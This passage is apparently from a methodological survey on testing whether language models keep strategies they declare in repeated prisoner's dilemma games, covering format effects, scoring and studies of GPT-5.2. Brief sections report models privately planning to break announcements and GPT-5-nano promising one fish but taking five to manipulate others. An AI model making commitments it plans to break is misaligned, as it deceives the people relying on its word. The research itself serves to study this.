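*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the format of such a text can affect a model's play. Models received the same strategic character in a plain, descriptive or tabular format, and pairs of matched models then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the plain version and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive one. DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate differed by at most 7.7 percentage points between any two formats. These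 texts were assigned characters, not the models' own declarations, but a tester who replaces a model's declaration with a table of moves could cause a similar shift.

The self-description test should keep everything except the declaration the same, including the payoffs, the move names and the stated length. The tester also needs to know how consistently the model declares the rule. Suppose a model declares Grim in 60 of 100 fresh conversations and Tit-for-Tat in the other 40, and in each conversation plays by the rule it would have declared there. In a round that separates the two rules, it will match Grim only 60 per cent of the time, even though each declaration was true in the conversation where the model made it. This problem doesn't arise when the declaration is visible.

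The two tests may also give different results for reasons unrelated to whether the declaration is true, because making a statement can affect play (see "Getting the declaration and turning it into an exact rule").

### Names, order and layout

Most experimenters avoid calling the moves "cooperate" and "defect", because these words carry moral overtones and may remind a model of well-known strategies. Neutral letters solve this problem, but if the model has declared a rule such as "cooperate unless betrayed twice", the tester has to tell it which letter counts as a betrayal, which brings the moral language back. It is simpler to explain the game with neutral letters from the start and have the model declare its rule in them.

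Labelling the options with letters can still bias the results, because a model may favour one letter or whichever option comes first. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) left several open models out of its main experiments because these models chose the first option more than 95 per cent of the time. If the prompt had always listed cooperation first, such a model would have looked like Always Cooperate. The remedy is to use each letter for cooperation in half the trials, and to list cooperation first in half the trials with each letter. That makes four versions of every prompt, so the number of trials for each history should be a multiple of four.

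The story around the game and the layout of the history have smaller effects, at least on average cooperation. Ye and colleagues tried three framings of the game, one of them moral and one about risk, and several ways of presenting past rounds, as a table or a narrative and with or without summary statistics. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between two versions, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other. Each version had 30 games, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

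| Model | Framing of the game | Layout of the history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3* | 6.2* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3* | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.8* | 1.0 |

The layout of the history can affect how well a model follows a particular rule even if it doesn't change average cooperation. A summary such as "the other player has defected twice" does the counting for a model that declared two strikes in total, but it doesn't help a model that declared two strikes in a row, because it doesn't show whether the defections were consecutive. A plain list of rounds leaves the counting to the model under either rule.

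The list of past rounds should also be complete. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) showed a model only the last ten rounds of a thirty-round game, and they note that different types of opponent can then look the same. A shortened list can also omit a round that the model's own rule depends on. If the partner defects only in round 1, a Grim player defects from round 2 onwards. By round 12, a ten-round list shows the player's defections but not the partner's defection that triggered them.

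Showing a model more history can also change how it plays. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated with each other in 92.1 per cent of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when they saw the last two rounds, but in 20.6 per cent when they saw the last 80. A model might therefore follow its declared strategy in short tests but not in long games, so the tester should report how many past rounds the model saw.

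### Stating the length of the game

A written record never has to reach the end of the game, so the tester can easily leave the length open. Lorè and colleagues, for example, told the model in their neutral prompt that the game would continue for "an undetermined number of rounds" and that nobody would announce the end in advance. Leaving the length open keeps reasoning about the last round out of the test.

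Stating the number of rounds can change behaviour, but the effect varies between models. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma generally incurred lower penalties, a sign of more cooperation, when they did not know the number of rounds. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue. GPT-5 did change its play in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games. Whichever option the tester chooses, the model should have the same information when it declares its rule and when it plays.

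### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

The same principle applies to any explanation of the partner's defections. Experiments by Akata and colleagues show how much one sentence of explanation can change a model's play. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, play ten-round games. The prompt stated the number of rounds and called the moves F and J. Players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. The program restated the full history before each move, and GPT-4 answered with a single letter at temperature 0.

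One of the scripted partners defected in round 1 and cooperated in the remaining nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in every later round. The researchers tried two changes to the prompt to test whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that the partner was cooperating again. The study's 2023 preprint gives the results by round.

| What the prompt told GPT-4 about its partner | What GPT-4 did |
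|---|---|
| nothing | cooperated in round 1, then defected nine times |
| that it could sometimes make mistakes | started cooperating again in round 3 |
| that it would defect once and otherwise cooperate | defected in all ten rounds |

Without an explanation, GPT-4's moves match Grim. They also match Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which keeps defecting against a cooperator because doing so earns 10. The partner would have had to defect a second time to separate the two rules. GPT-4 also played a partner who always defected. Win-Stay Lose-Shift would have alternated between C and D in that game, defecting in half the rounds, but GPT-4 defected in 90 per cent. Of the five standard rules, only Grim fits both games.

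GPT-4's behaviour also earned it more points against the partner who defected once, 90 compared with the 72 it would have earned by always cooperating. But maximising points alone can't explain its play, because it cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated and so gave up 20 points.

When the prompt included a sentence about the partner possibly making mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3, as Tit-for-Tat prescribes. If GPT-4 had declared Grim under the original prompt and the tester had added this sentence only for the test, a true declaration would have looked false. A tester who wants to know whether a model's rule makes exceptions for mistakes should ask for the declaration after telling the model that mistakes are possible.

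The researchers varied the order and names of the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. Both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. So GPT-4's unforgiving play was fairly robust to wording, but it changed with information about the partner. GPT-4 never declared a rule, but Akata and colleagues suggest asking models to report their strategies and comparing the reports with the models' moves.

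The result is weak evidence about newer models. Pal and colleagues tested five models on the history GPT-4 faced in round 3, (C,D) and then (D,C), and the models ranged from never cooperating to always cooperating, though the payoffs and wording were different from GPT-4's.

### How models treat turns they did not write

A written record of moves will mislead the tester if the model doesn't accept the moves as its own. Models do respond to invented histories. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history in long games with made-up cooperative rounds, keeping the prompt the same length, cooperation recovered substantially. But a model can respond to a record without treating it as its own past.

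In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has inserted or edited their earlier output. They first found trivial questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. In one version of the experiment, they then wrote a fake earlier reply in which the model chose the other option, and asked the model for its final answer.

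Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference. In 28 per cent of these trials it did so but, when asked afterwards, said that the invented reply was its own. In another 4 per cent it recognised the reply as foreign but went along with it. Across three kinds of insertion, it recognised as foreign between 9 and 35 per cent of the texts that opposed its preferences, and it never rejected an unaltered text. When models only had to continue altered conversations, they almost never mentioned the alteration, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

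A tester therefore can't assume that a model accepts a record just because it doesn't object. Suppose a model that strongly prefers to cooperate reads a record in which it has been punishing its partner, as its declared rule requires. It may go back to cooperating because the recorded moves are unlike its usual play, and the tester would count this as a broken declaration. In a live game, the model would either have punished the partner itself or departed from its rule sooner.

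G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a subtler effect. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain. Chat-trained models had lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading text by other models. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. They conclude that a model behaves differently after inserted text than it does naturally. If this carries over to games, a model could seem to break its declared strategy more often in an invented conversation than in live play.

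Neither study used repeated games, and both mainly used passages of prose. A list of moves written as letters contains little style for a model to recognise. Wang and colleagues found that mismatched style mainly affected whether models recognised an insertion, while mismatched preferences mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer. Replacing an invented conversation with a bare list of moves should therefore make the insertion harder to recognise, but it should not stop a model from going back to its usual choice when the record shows it behaving out of character.

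### Comparing live and written versions

The most direct check is to present the same history both live and in writing. The tester has the model play live games against the scripted partner, collects the histories that occur, and shows each one as a written record in fresh conversations. If the model cooperates at about the same rate in both formats, the tester has some reason to trust the written format for similar histories. With 50 trials of each version and cooperation near one half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 percentage points, so detecting smaller differences takes more trials.

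This comparison covers few histories in which the model departed from its own declared strategy, and those are where a written record is most useful and most suspect. But models do slip in live games, and when one does, the tester can save the game and compare the model's next move in copies of it with its next move when given a written record of the same rounds. If the moves match after real slips, results from records with invented slips become more credible.

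When live and written replies differ, the tester should first check whether software has altered the messages. Wang and colleagues found that their software for reloading conversations had inserted hidden tags into some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing messages. The tester should therefore compare the raw text sent to the model in both versions, not just what appears on screen.

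The tester can also ask whether the model believes it made the recorded moves, or whether it thinks the game is a test. The tester should ask after the model has moved, in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, warning models in advance made them better at recognising insertions, but also made them disown more of their own text. The tester should ask the same questions after some games the model actually played, because if it doubts its own moves there too, its doubts about the moves the tester wrote don't show that it detected them.

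## Scoring the moves

The simplest way to score a model is to count the rounds in which its move matches its declared rule, but a model can score well this way even if its declaration is false. Suppose a model declares Tit-for-Two-Tats but plays Tit-for-Tat, and its partner defects once, in round 8 of a 20-round game. The two rules prescribe different moves only in round 9, so the model's moves match its declaration in 19 of the 20 rounds, or 95 per cent. A model that made the same declaration but always cooperated would score 100 per cent.

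The score also depends on when the partner defects. A model that declares Grim but plays Tit-for-Tat scores 45 per cent if the partner defects only in round 8, because Grim prescribes defection for the rest of the game but the model returns to cooperation in round 10. The same model scores 95 per cent if the partner defects only in round 18.

### Counting only the diagnostic rounds

The tester should therefore score the diagnostic rounds separately, one rival at a time. Suppose a model has declared Tit-for-Two-Tats and the partner plays D C D D C. When the seven rivals from the eight-rule table are considered together, rounds 2 to 6 are all diagnostic. A model that actually plays "two strikes in a row" matches its declaration in four of these five rounds. But it departs from its declaration in round 6, the only round that separates the two rules.

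Rounds that aren't diagnostic are still useful. If a model defects in a round where the declared rule and every rival rule prescribe cooperation, it either made a mistake or is following a rule that isn't on the list.

### From replies to odds

The likelihood formula from strategy frequency estimation converts these counts into odds. With a slip rate of 5 per cent, each mismatch lowers a rule's likelihood by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05) compared with a match.

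Suppose the model replies C C C C D C to the partner's D C D D C. All six replies match Tit-for-Two-Tats, which has a likelihood of 0.95^6, or about 0.74. The strategy "Two strikes in a row" prescribes defection in round 6, so its likelihood is 0.95^5 × 0.05, or about 0.04. The table gives the odds for Tit-for-Two-Tats against each of its seven rivals.

| Rival | Rounds in which the reply contradicts it | Odds in favour of Tit-for-Two-Tats |
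|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 5 | 19 |
| Two strikes in a row | 6 | 19 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 2, 4 | 361 |
| Two strikes in total | 4, 6 | 361 |
| Two strikes and a fresh count | 4, 5 | 361 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 2, 4, 6 | 6,859 |
| Grim | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 130,321 |

The row for Win-Stay Lose-Shift uses the moves the model actually made.

If the tester considered all eight rules equally likely beforehand, this one game raises the probability of Tit-for-Two-Tats to about 90 per cent. Nearly all the remaining probability is split between the rules Always Cooperate and two strikes in a row, since either would fit the moves if the model had slipped once. A second game with the same replies raises the probability of Tit-for-Two-Tats to 99.4 per cent.

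These probabilities apply only if the model follows one of the eight rules. The sequence cannot distinguish Tit-for-Two-Tats from its variant that punishes for exactly one round, so the odds between those two stay even no matter how many times the tester repeats this game.

The tester should also check whether the best rule on the list fits well in absolute terms. A player with a slip rate of 5 per cent slips two or more times in six rounds only about 3 per cent of the time. If the best rule fails to predict two of the six replies, the model is probably following a rule that isn't on the list, even if the odds strongly favour the best rule over the others listed.

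### Choosing a slip rate

The odds depend heavily on the slip rate. A mismatch divides a rule's odds by 99 if the slip rate is 1 per cent, but only by 4 if it is 20 per cent. The tester should fix the rate before seeing the replies, or report the odds for several rates.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, the economists Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos estimated slip rates of 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9.0 to 16.5 per cent for people. Taking those rates as a rough guide, a move that doesn't match a rule lowers the rule's likelihood, relative to a move that does, by a factor of 28 to 41 for the model and 5 to 10 for a person.

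However, an estimated slip rate includes every move that the candidate rules fail to explain, accidental or not. It also averages over whole games. A model may almost never slip while both players cooperate but be much less consistent after a betrayal, which is when most diagnostic rounds occur. An estimate from cooperative rounds would then make the odds look stronger than they are. The tester can avoid this problem by repeating each diagnostic history and measuring how consistently the model responds to it.

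### How many repetitions

If a model gives the declared reply all n times at a given history, n limits how often it could be departing from the rule there. For a departure rate d, the probability of n conforming replies is (1 − d)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest d compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| Conforming replies, with no departures | Highest compatible departure rate |
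|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the tester allows for slips, a few departures should not count as a failure. A model with a true slip rate of 5 per cent makes six or more departures in 50 replies about 4 per cent of the time, so failing a model at six departures seems reasonable for one history. If the tester applies that threshold to each of ten histories, the same model will fail at least one of them in about 32 per cent of tests. Raising the threshold to eight departures lowers this to about 3 per cent.

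The 50 replies don't show how the model would respond to other histories. In Pal and colleagues' trials, GPT-4o always punished a defection in the last round, as Grim prescribes, but usually forgave one from the round before. More trials that showed only the last round would not have revealed this. Once a model has answered consistently at one history, the tester will usually learn more from trying a new history than from repeating the same one.

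A tester who repeats identical prompts may also learn little about other wordings. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one version, the payoffs gave the matching player no reason to prefer either option. When allowed to reason first, Google's Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies in that role. A tester who repeated one wording forty times would have mistaken this for a firm preference for one option.

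Foster used 12 wordings for each decision, combining three pairs of letters with both assignments of letters to options and both orders. If a model always answers a given wording the same way, the effective sample size is closer to the number of wordings than to the number of replies. If the wordings are treated as a random sample, a model that follows its rule on all 12 could still depart from it on up to 22 per cent of similar wordings.

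If a model answers immediately and the tester has access to its output probabilities, the tester can get the cooperation rate for a prompt from a single request by reading the probability the model assigns to each move. Lorè and colleagues used such probabilities in their replay experiment. If the model reasons before it moves, the probability depends on what it has just written, so the tester still has to sample many lines of reasoning.

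### Rules with chance in them

The likelihood method still works if a model declares that it will forgive each betrayal with probability 1/3. The factor for each reply is then the probability that the declared rule gives to the model's move. Ignoring slips, the factor after a betrayal is 1/3 if the model cooperates and 2/3 if it defects.

A single reply is weak evidence about whether a player follows a declared rule of forgiving one time in three. If the rival hypothesis is a player that always punishes but slips 5 per cent of the time, one punishment favours the rival by a factor of only 0.95/0.67, or about 1.4, while one act of forgiveness favours the declared rule by a factor of nearly 7. Ten punishments in a row favour the rival by a factor of about 35, and a player following the declared rule would produce such a run in only 1.7 per cent of tests.

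Detecting a smaller difference takes more replies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model forgives half the time instead of one time in three, the tester needs about 65 replies. Distinguishing one in three from one in four takes about 240. With 50 replies, a model that exactly follows its declared rule of forgiving one time in three could easily forgive between 20 and 46 per cent of the time.

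Current models have trouble producing such probabilities. Foster tested this with a task that had no partner and no payoffs. He gave each model two letters and told it to choose one of them, the target letter, with a stated probability from 1 to 99 per cent. In one version, the model could request a random number between 0 and 1 before choosing. The table shows how often six models chose the target letter at three of the nine probabilities tested. All the models reasoned before answering. Figures are percentages, based on 120 choices per cell for the first three models and 480 for the others.

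| Model | Target 10: no random number | Target 10: random number | Target 33: no random number | Target 33: random number | Target 50: no random number | Target 50: random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 84.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 70.0 | 48.5 |
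| Qwen3.8 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2.1 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 31.9 | 89.6 | 47.1 |

Without a random number, no model reliably produced the stated probabilities. When those probabilities favoured one letter, the models almost always chose it. Even Gemini's 50.8 per cent is misleading, because it is the average of 35 per cent when the named letter came first in the prompt and 67 per cent when it came second. Across all nine probabilities, the average error was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points without random numbers and between 0.9 and 3.0 with them. A perfect randomiser would have erred by about 2.5 points with 120 choices and 1.3 with 480.

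The models weren't playing a repeated game, and the prompt gave them the probabilities instead of having them declare their own. Still, the results suggest that a model that declares it will forgive one time in three will rarely do so at that rate without a source of random numbers. A tester can provide such a source but should record whether the model uses it. Gemma 4 requested a random number for every choice in this task, but for only 7 per cent of decisions in the versions of matching pennies where one of the matching player's prizes was larger.

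A model that sees its own earlier choices can get closer to the target frequency without choosing randomly. Gemma 4 was not the only model to alternate. In Foster's ten-choice sequences, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive choices when the target was one half. When the target was one in three, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would have produced exactly three in about 12 sequences.

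The result of testing a declared forgiveness rate therefore depends on which betrayals the tester counts. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 almost never chose the less likely letter at the start of a sequence. If a model behaved this way in a game, a tester who scored only its reply to the first betrayal, in many fresh conversations, would find almost no forgiveness, while one who scored whole games would find a rate close to 30 per cent.

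The tester should report the forgiveness rate separately for the first betrayal, the second and so on, and check how much the number of forgiven betrayals varies from game to game. If forgiveness is random, the rate should be the same for each betrayal and the number should vary. If the model forgives exactly every third betrayal, it is following a deterministic rule based on a count. This breaks the declaration if the model meant "one in three" as a probability, but not if it meant a schedule, so the tester should settle which it meant before the test.

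### GPT-5.2 and the rules it stated

*Playing Against the Machine* is the published study that comes closest to testing declared rules. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Of these, 180 played against GPT-5.2 and the other 54 against each other. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing.

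Among the people who played GPT-5.2, 54 could not chat with it, 72 could chat before the first round of each game, and 54 could chat before every round. The model's input included the full conversation and history of the current game but nothing from earlier games. The study therefore tests whether players follow a rule they have just announced and can still see.

A computer program searched the players' messages for wording that identified a rule. The players had not been asked to declare one. The program labelled a message Tit-for-Tat if, for example, the player promised to answer a defection with a defection in the next round, and Grim only if the player made clear that the punishment would be permanent. On messages set aside for checking, the program agreed with the final human labels in 87 per cent of cases. Two human coders had agreed with each other in 77 per cent of cases. The program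 classed six of the 18 Grim statements as conditional cooperation with an unspecified punishment.

Anwar and Georgalos then compared the stated rules with the moves that followed. The table gives the results for rules stated before the first round, which the players could not later revise in conversation.

| | Tit-for-Tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 268 | 101 |
| First move matched the rule | 95.9% | 88.1% |
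| Games scored in full | 253 | 83 |
| Every move in the game matched | 89.7% | 79.5% |
| Rounds scored | 1,092 | 359 |
| Moves that matched | 95.8% | 91.6% |

### How much of this tested the rules

The first-move figures show only how often the players opened with cooperation, as every nice rule prescribes.

The figures for whole games contain little evidence about punishment. When players could chat only before the first round, cooperation broke down in 26.8 per cent of games, and 15.8 per cent of all rounds followed a defection by either player. The other 84 per cent of rounds can't be used to tell the nice rules apart. Anwar and Georgalos warn of this problem in their estimates of players' strategies, and it applies equally to the rates at which players kept to their stated rules.

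The paper doesn't report how many of the scored games included a defection. If the average rate applies, about 68 of the 253 Tit-for-Tat games included one. A player can break a nice rule only in a game where somebody defects, so all 26 games with a mismatch must be among these. On this estimate, players kept to Tit-for-Tat in about 60 per cent of the games with a defection, compared with the reported 89.7 per cent of all Tit-for-Tat games. For Grim, about 22 games would have included a defection, and 17 had a mismatch.

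These estimates are rough, especially for Grim, because cooperation may have broken down more often than average in games that followed a Grim statement. Some mismatches were also first-round defections rather than failures to punish. After 12 of the 101 Grim statements, the speaker defected before the partner had done anything, which could account for most of the 17 games with a mismatch.

The table also combines statements by people and by GPT-5.2. The breakdown by speaker in the appendix implies that the model made 250 of the 268 Tit-for-Tat statements and 84 of the 101 Grim statements. People made the other 17 Grim statements, and 17 Grim games had a mismatch, so the published totals can't rule out that people were responsible for every mismatch and that GPT-5.2 never broke Grim. People made only 18 Tit-for-Tat statements, so the model was responsible for at least eight of the 26 Tit-for-Tat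 games with a mismatch.

The appendix gives separate results for GPT-5.2 only for games in which players could chat before every round. In those games, the researchers scored only the next move after each message. That move matched the model's stated rule after 390 of 436 Tit-for-Tat statements and 12 of 14 Grim statements.

| What the researchers scored | Number scored | From GPT-5.2 | After a defection |
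|---|---|---|---|
| First move after stating Tit-for-Tat | 268 moves | 250 | none |
| First move after stating Grim | 101 moves | 84 | none |
| Whole games after stating Tit-for-Tat | 1,092 rounds in 253 games | at least 235 games | unreported; about 170 rounds at the average rate |
| Whole games after stating Grim | 359 rounds in 83 games | at least 66 games | unreported; about 57 rounds at the average rate |
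| Next move after stating Tit-for-Tat, with chat every round | 443 moves | 436 | unreported |
| Next move after stating Grim, with chat every round | 15 moves | 14 | unreported |
| Next move after a threat, with chat every round | 108 moves | at least 94 | all 108 |

### Who failed to carry out threats

Only the last row of the table consists entirely of replies to a defection. It covers 108 cases in which a player made a threat after the partner had defected in the previous round. The player then defected in 54 of them. Anwar and Georgalos base one of their main findings on this row, concluding that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

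But GPT-5.2 made all but about 14 of the 558 threats in this part of the experiment, and people made the rest, so at least 94 of the 108 scored threats were the model's. GPT-5.2 defected after 43 to 57 per cent of its scored threats, depending on how often people defected after theirs. The finding is mostly about the model and provides very little evidence about whether people carry out their threats.

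It also doesn't clearly show that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. The researchers' coding guide gives "if you play B, I'll switch to B next round" (B means defect) as an example of announcing punishment. If the model writes this after the partner has already defected, it may be forgiving that defection and threatening to punish only the next one. Cooperating in the coming round would then be consistent with the threat. To score the threat, a tester would need to know which defection it referred to, and then have the partner defect again.

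### GPT-5.2's estimated strategies

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated GPT-5.2's strategies from its moves alone, using strategy frequency estimation. The table shows each strategy's estimated share in per cent. The two-round punisher cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for two rounds.

| Strategy | No chat | Chat before the first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
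| Tit-for-Tat | 90.3 | 47.3 | 64.2 |
| Grim | 7.5 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Always Cooperate | 0.0 | 5.0 | 23.3 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Two-round punisher | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Always Defect | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The shares vary widely, but the researchers attribute this to the histories the model faced, not to any change in the model. People defected far more often without chat, which gave the model many more chances to respond to defection. As evidence that the model didn't change, the researchers note that it opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more in every condition.

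Their explanation is plausible, since Tit-for-Tat and Grim look the same until a partner defects and then returns to cooperation. But the model's opening moves don't support it, because all the nice rules on the list open with cooperation. The model's messages may also have changed how it responded to defection. With chat before the first round, 17 per cent of its messages stated Grim, and the estimated share of Grim was 43 per cent. With chat before every round, the figures were 1.6 and 0 per cent.

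The estimated and stated shares match more closely for Tit-for-Tat and Grim combined than for each rule separately. Before the first round, GPT-5.2 stated Tit-for-Tat three times as often as Grim, yet the two estimated shares are nearly equal. The program tends to miss Grim statements, but this explains only part of the difference. If it missed a third of them throughout, the true share of Grim statements would be about 26 per cent. The model also made unspecified conditional statements 28 per cent of the time, and it may have gone on to play like Grim in some of those games.

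### Studies that carry out part of the procedure

No published study appears to run the whole procedure, from obtaining an exact declaration to scoring replies on constructed histories. Anwar and Georgalos scored rules only on the histories that arose in play.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what three leading models planned privately, announced to the other players and then did over ten rounds of six games. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already privately planned to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. But the models announced only their next action, not a conditional rule.

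*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes similar experiments with promised actions. In a game about a shared fishery, GPT-5-nano announced that it would take one fish and then took five. The researchers graded the models' written reasoning on a five-point scale, from no mention of the earlier promise to explicit planning of how to manipulate others with announcements.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each model described a complete strategy in ordinary language. In a second request, the researchers asked it to turn the description into a program that chose a move for any history. They ran the programs on sample histories to make sure they worked, but deliberately accepted programs with faulty strategic logic, so they did not check whether the programs matched the descriptions. A separating sequence would have made that check easy, though it would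 have tested how well the model translates a rule into code, not how it plays.

Scripted partners already exist too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* lists 13 fixed strategies that models played against, including one that punishes with increasingly long runs of defection. The researchers chose these strategies as standard reference points, whereas a tester would choose the partner's moves to suit the rule the model had declared.

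A small extension of Anwar and Georgalos's experiment would supply the missing step. A tester could take 50 conversations in which GPT-5.2 stated Tit-for-Tat before play and 50 in which it stated Grim, and continue each with a scripted partner who defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. In round 3 of every game, the two rules would then prescribe different moves, cooperation for Tit-for-Tat and defection for Grim. The test would take 300 requests to the model.

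## Finding out why a model departed from its declared rule

Suppose a tester runs that experiment, and a model that stated Grim cooperates in round 3, although its partner defected in round 1. The tester repeats the history 50 times and the model usually cooperates, so a slip is not the explanation. At least six others remain:

- The tester misread the declaration, and the model is following the rule it meant.
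- The model misread the history, for example by overlooking the defection.
- The model read the history correctly but can't work out what its rule prescribes there.
- The model can work this out, but reconsidered after the betrayal.
- The model made the statement to influence its partner and never planned to act on it.
- The statement never described how the model plays, though the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

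Only the last three are relevant to whether people can rely on what the model declares. The tester can often fix the others with a clearer question or a better layout of the record.

### Four questions about the same history

To narrow down the causes, the tester returns to the history at which the model departed from its rule and asks four questions:

1. What did each player do in each round?
2. What does the declared rule prescribe in the next round?
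3. Follow the declared rule exactly. What is your next move?
4. What is your next move?

The tester asks each question in a new conversation, with the same explanation of the game, declaration and record. Question 4 repeats the original test. If the tester asked everything in one conversation, a model that had just written "Grim prescribes defection" might defect only to be consistent with that answer.

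Even unanswered questions can affect a decision. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested how AI systems choose their next action in simulated households, customer service and other tasks. Listing factual questions without answers before the decision raised most systems' accuracy by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The tester should also ask all four questions within a few days, because providers update their models. When Li and colleagues repeated one hosted model's decisions five days later, 3.7 per cent of them had changed.

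The question about what happened is a comprehension check. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) introduced such checks to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with questions about the payoffs, the moves in particular rounds and the running totals. In a test of a declared rule, the questions must cover everything the rule depends on. Li and colleagues offer a way to verify this by grouping situations that share the same correct answers and seeing whether some action is right for every situation in a group. "What did your partner do in the last round?" fails for Grim. The correct answer is "cooperated" whether the partner played C C or D C, but Grim prescribes cooperation after C C and defection after D C. Asking for both players' moves in every round always passes, because a rule's move depends only on the history.

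The tester should ask the model which move the rule prescribes, once with the rule stated in the model's own words and once with it stated as the machine the tester wrote down. If the model consistently gives different moves for the two versions, the tester has probably misread an ambiguous declaration.

The instruction to follow the rule must leave no room for judgement. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) contains a usable example for a bargaining game. Its prompt defined cooperation and defection in terms of that game, gave Tit-for-Tat's first move and later replies, and told the model to "follow this strategy exactly, every round".

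Finally, the model should put its answer on a separate, labelled line. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their actions. A program that searched the models' free text for phrases such as "should raise" found mismatches in 22 to 33 per cent of the decisions it could read. When Wang took the stated decision from a labelled line instead, the rate fell to 0.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and zero for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The models had mentioned several options while reasoning, and the program often picked the wrong one.

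### What the answers point to

| What happened? | What does the rule prescribe? | Told to follow the rule | Free to choose | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | often wrong | often departs | departs | the model misread the history |
| right | different moves for the model's words and the tester's machine | follows its own words | follows its own words | the tester misread the declaration |
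| right | wrong or inconsistent | departs | departs | the model can't work out what its rule prescribes |
| right | right | departs | departs | the model can't turn the prescription into a move, or ignores the instruction |
| right | right | follows | departs | the model reconsidered, aimed the statement at its partner, or never played that way |
| right | right | follows | follows | a slip, or a difference between the original prompt and the new one |

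If the tester wrote the record, another possible reason for the departure is that the model doesn't treat the recorded moves as its own (see "Putting the history in front of the model").

A wrong answer about the history doesn't prove that misreading caused the departure. The six most accurate systems that Li and colleagues tested still chose the correct action in 62 to 70 per cent of the situations where they got at least one fact wrong. The tester can check for misreading by stating the relevant fact after the record, such as "Your partner defected in round 3." If the model still forgives, misreading was not the reason, or not the only one.

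A model may also encode information about its opponent that its answers leave out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models in repeated two-action games. They trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to estimate the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activations. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the ones the models stated.

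In round 15, the probes could read the opponent's first and most recent moves most easily from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, and those in the middle least easily. A tester who suspects misreading can therefore change the round in which the opponent defects. If a model punishes a defection in round 1 and one in the last round, but not one in the middle, it has probably overlooked the middle one. It can't be forgiving defections because they are old, since the one in round 1 is older.

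### When a model has the facts but makes the wrong move

Li and colleagues found that a system can read a record and apply a rule correctly as separate tasks, yet fail when it has to do both together. They built 1,200 situations in which an ordered list of four rules determined the correct choice, with a default action if none applied. A record of events determined which rules applied. Most of their systems choose from a list of options in a single pass, without writing any reasoning.

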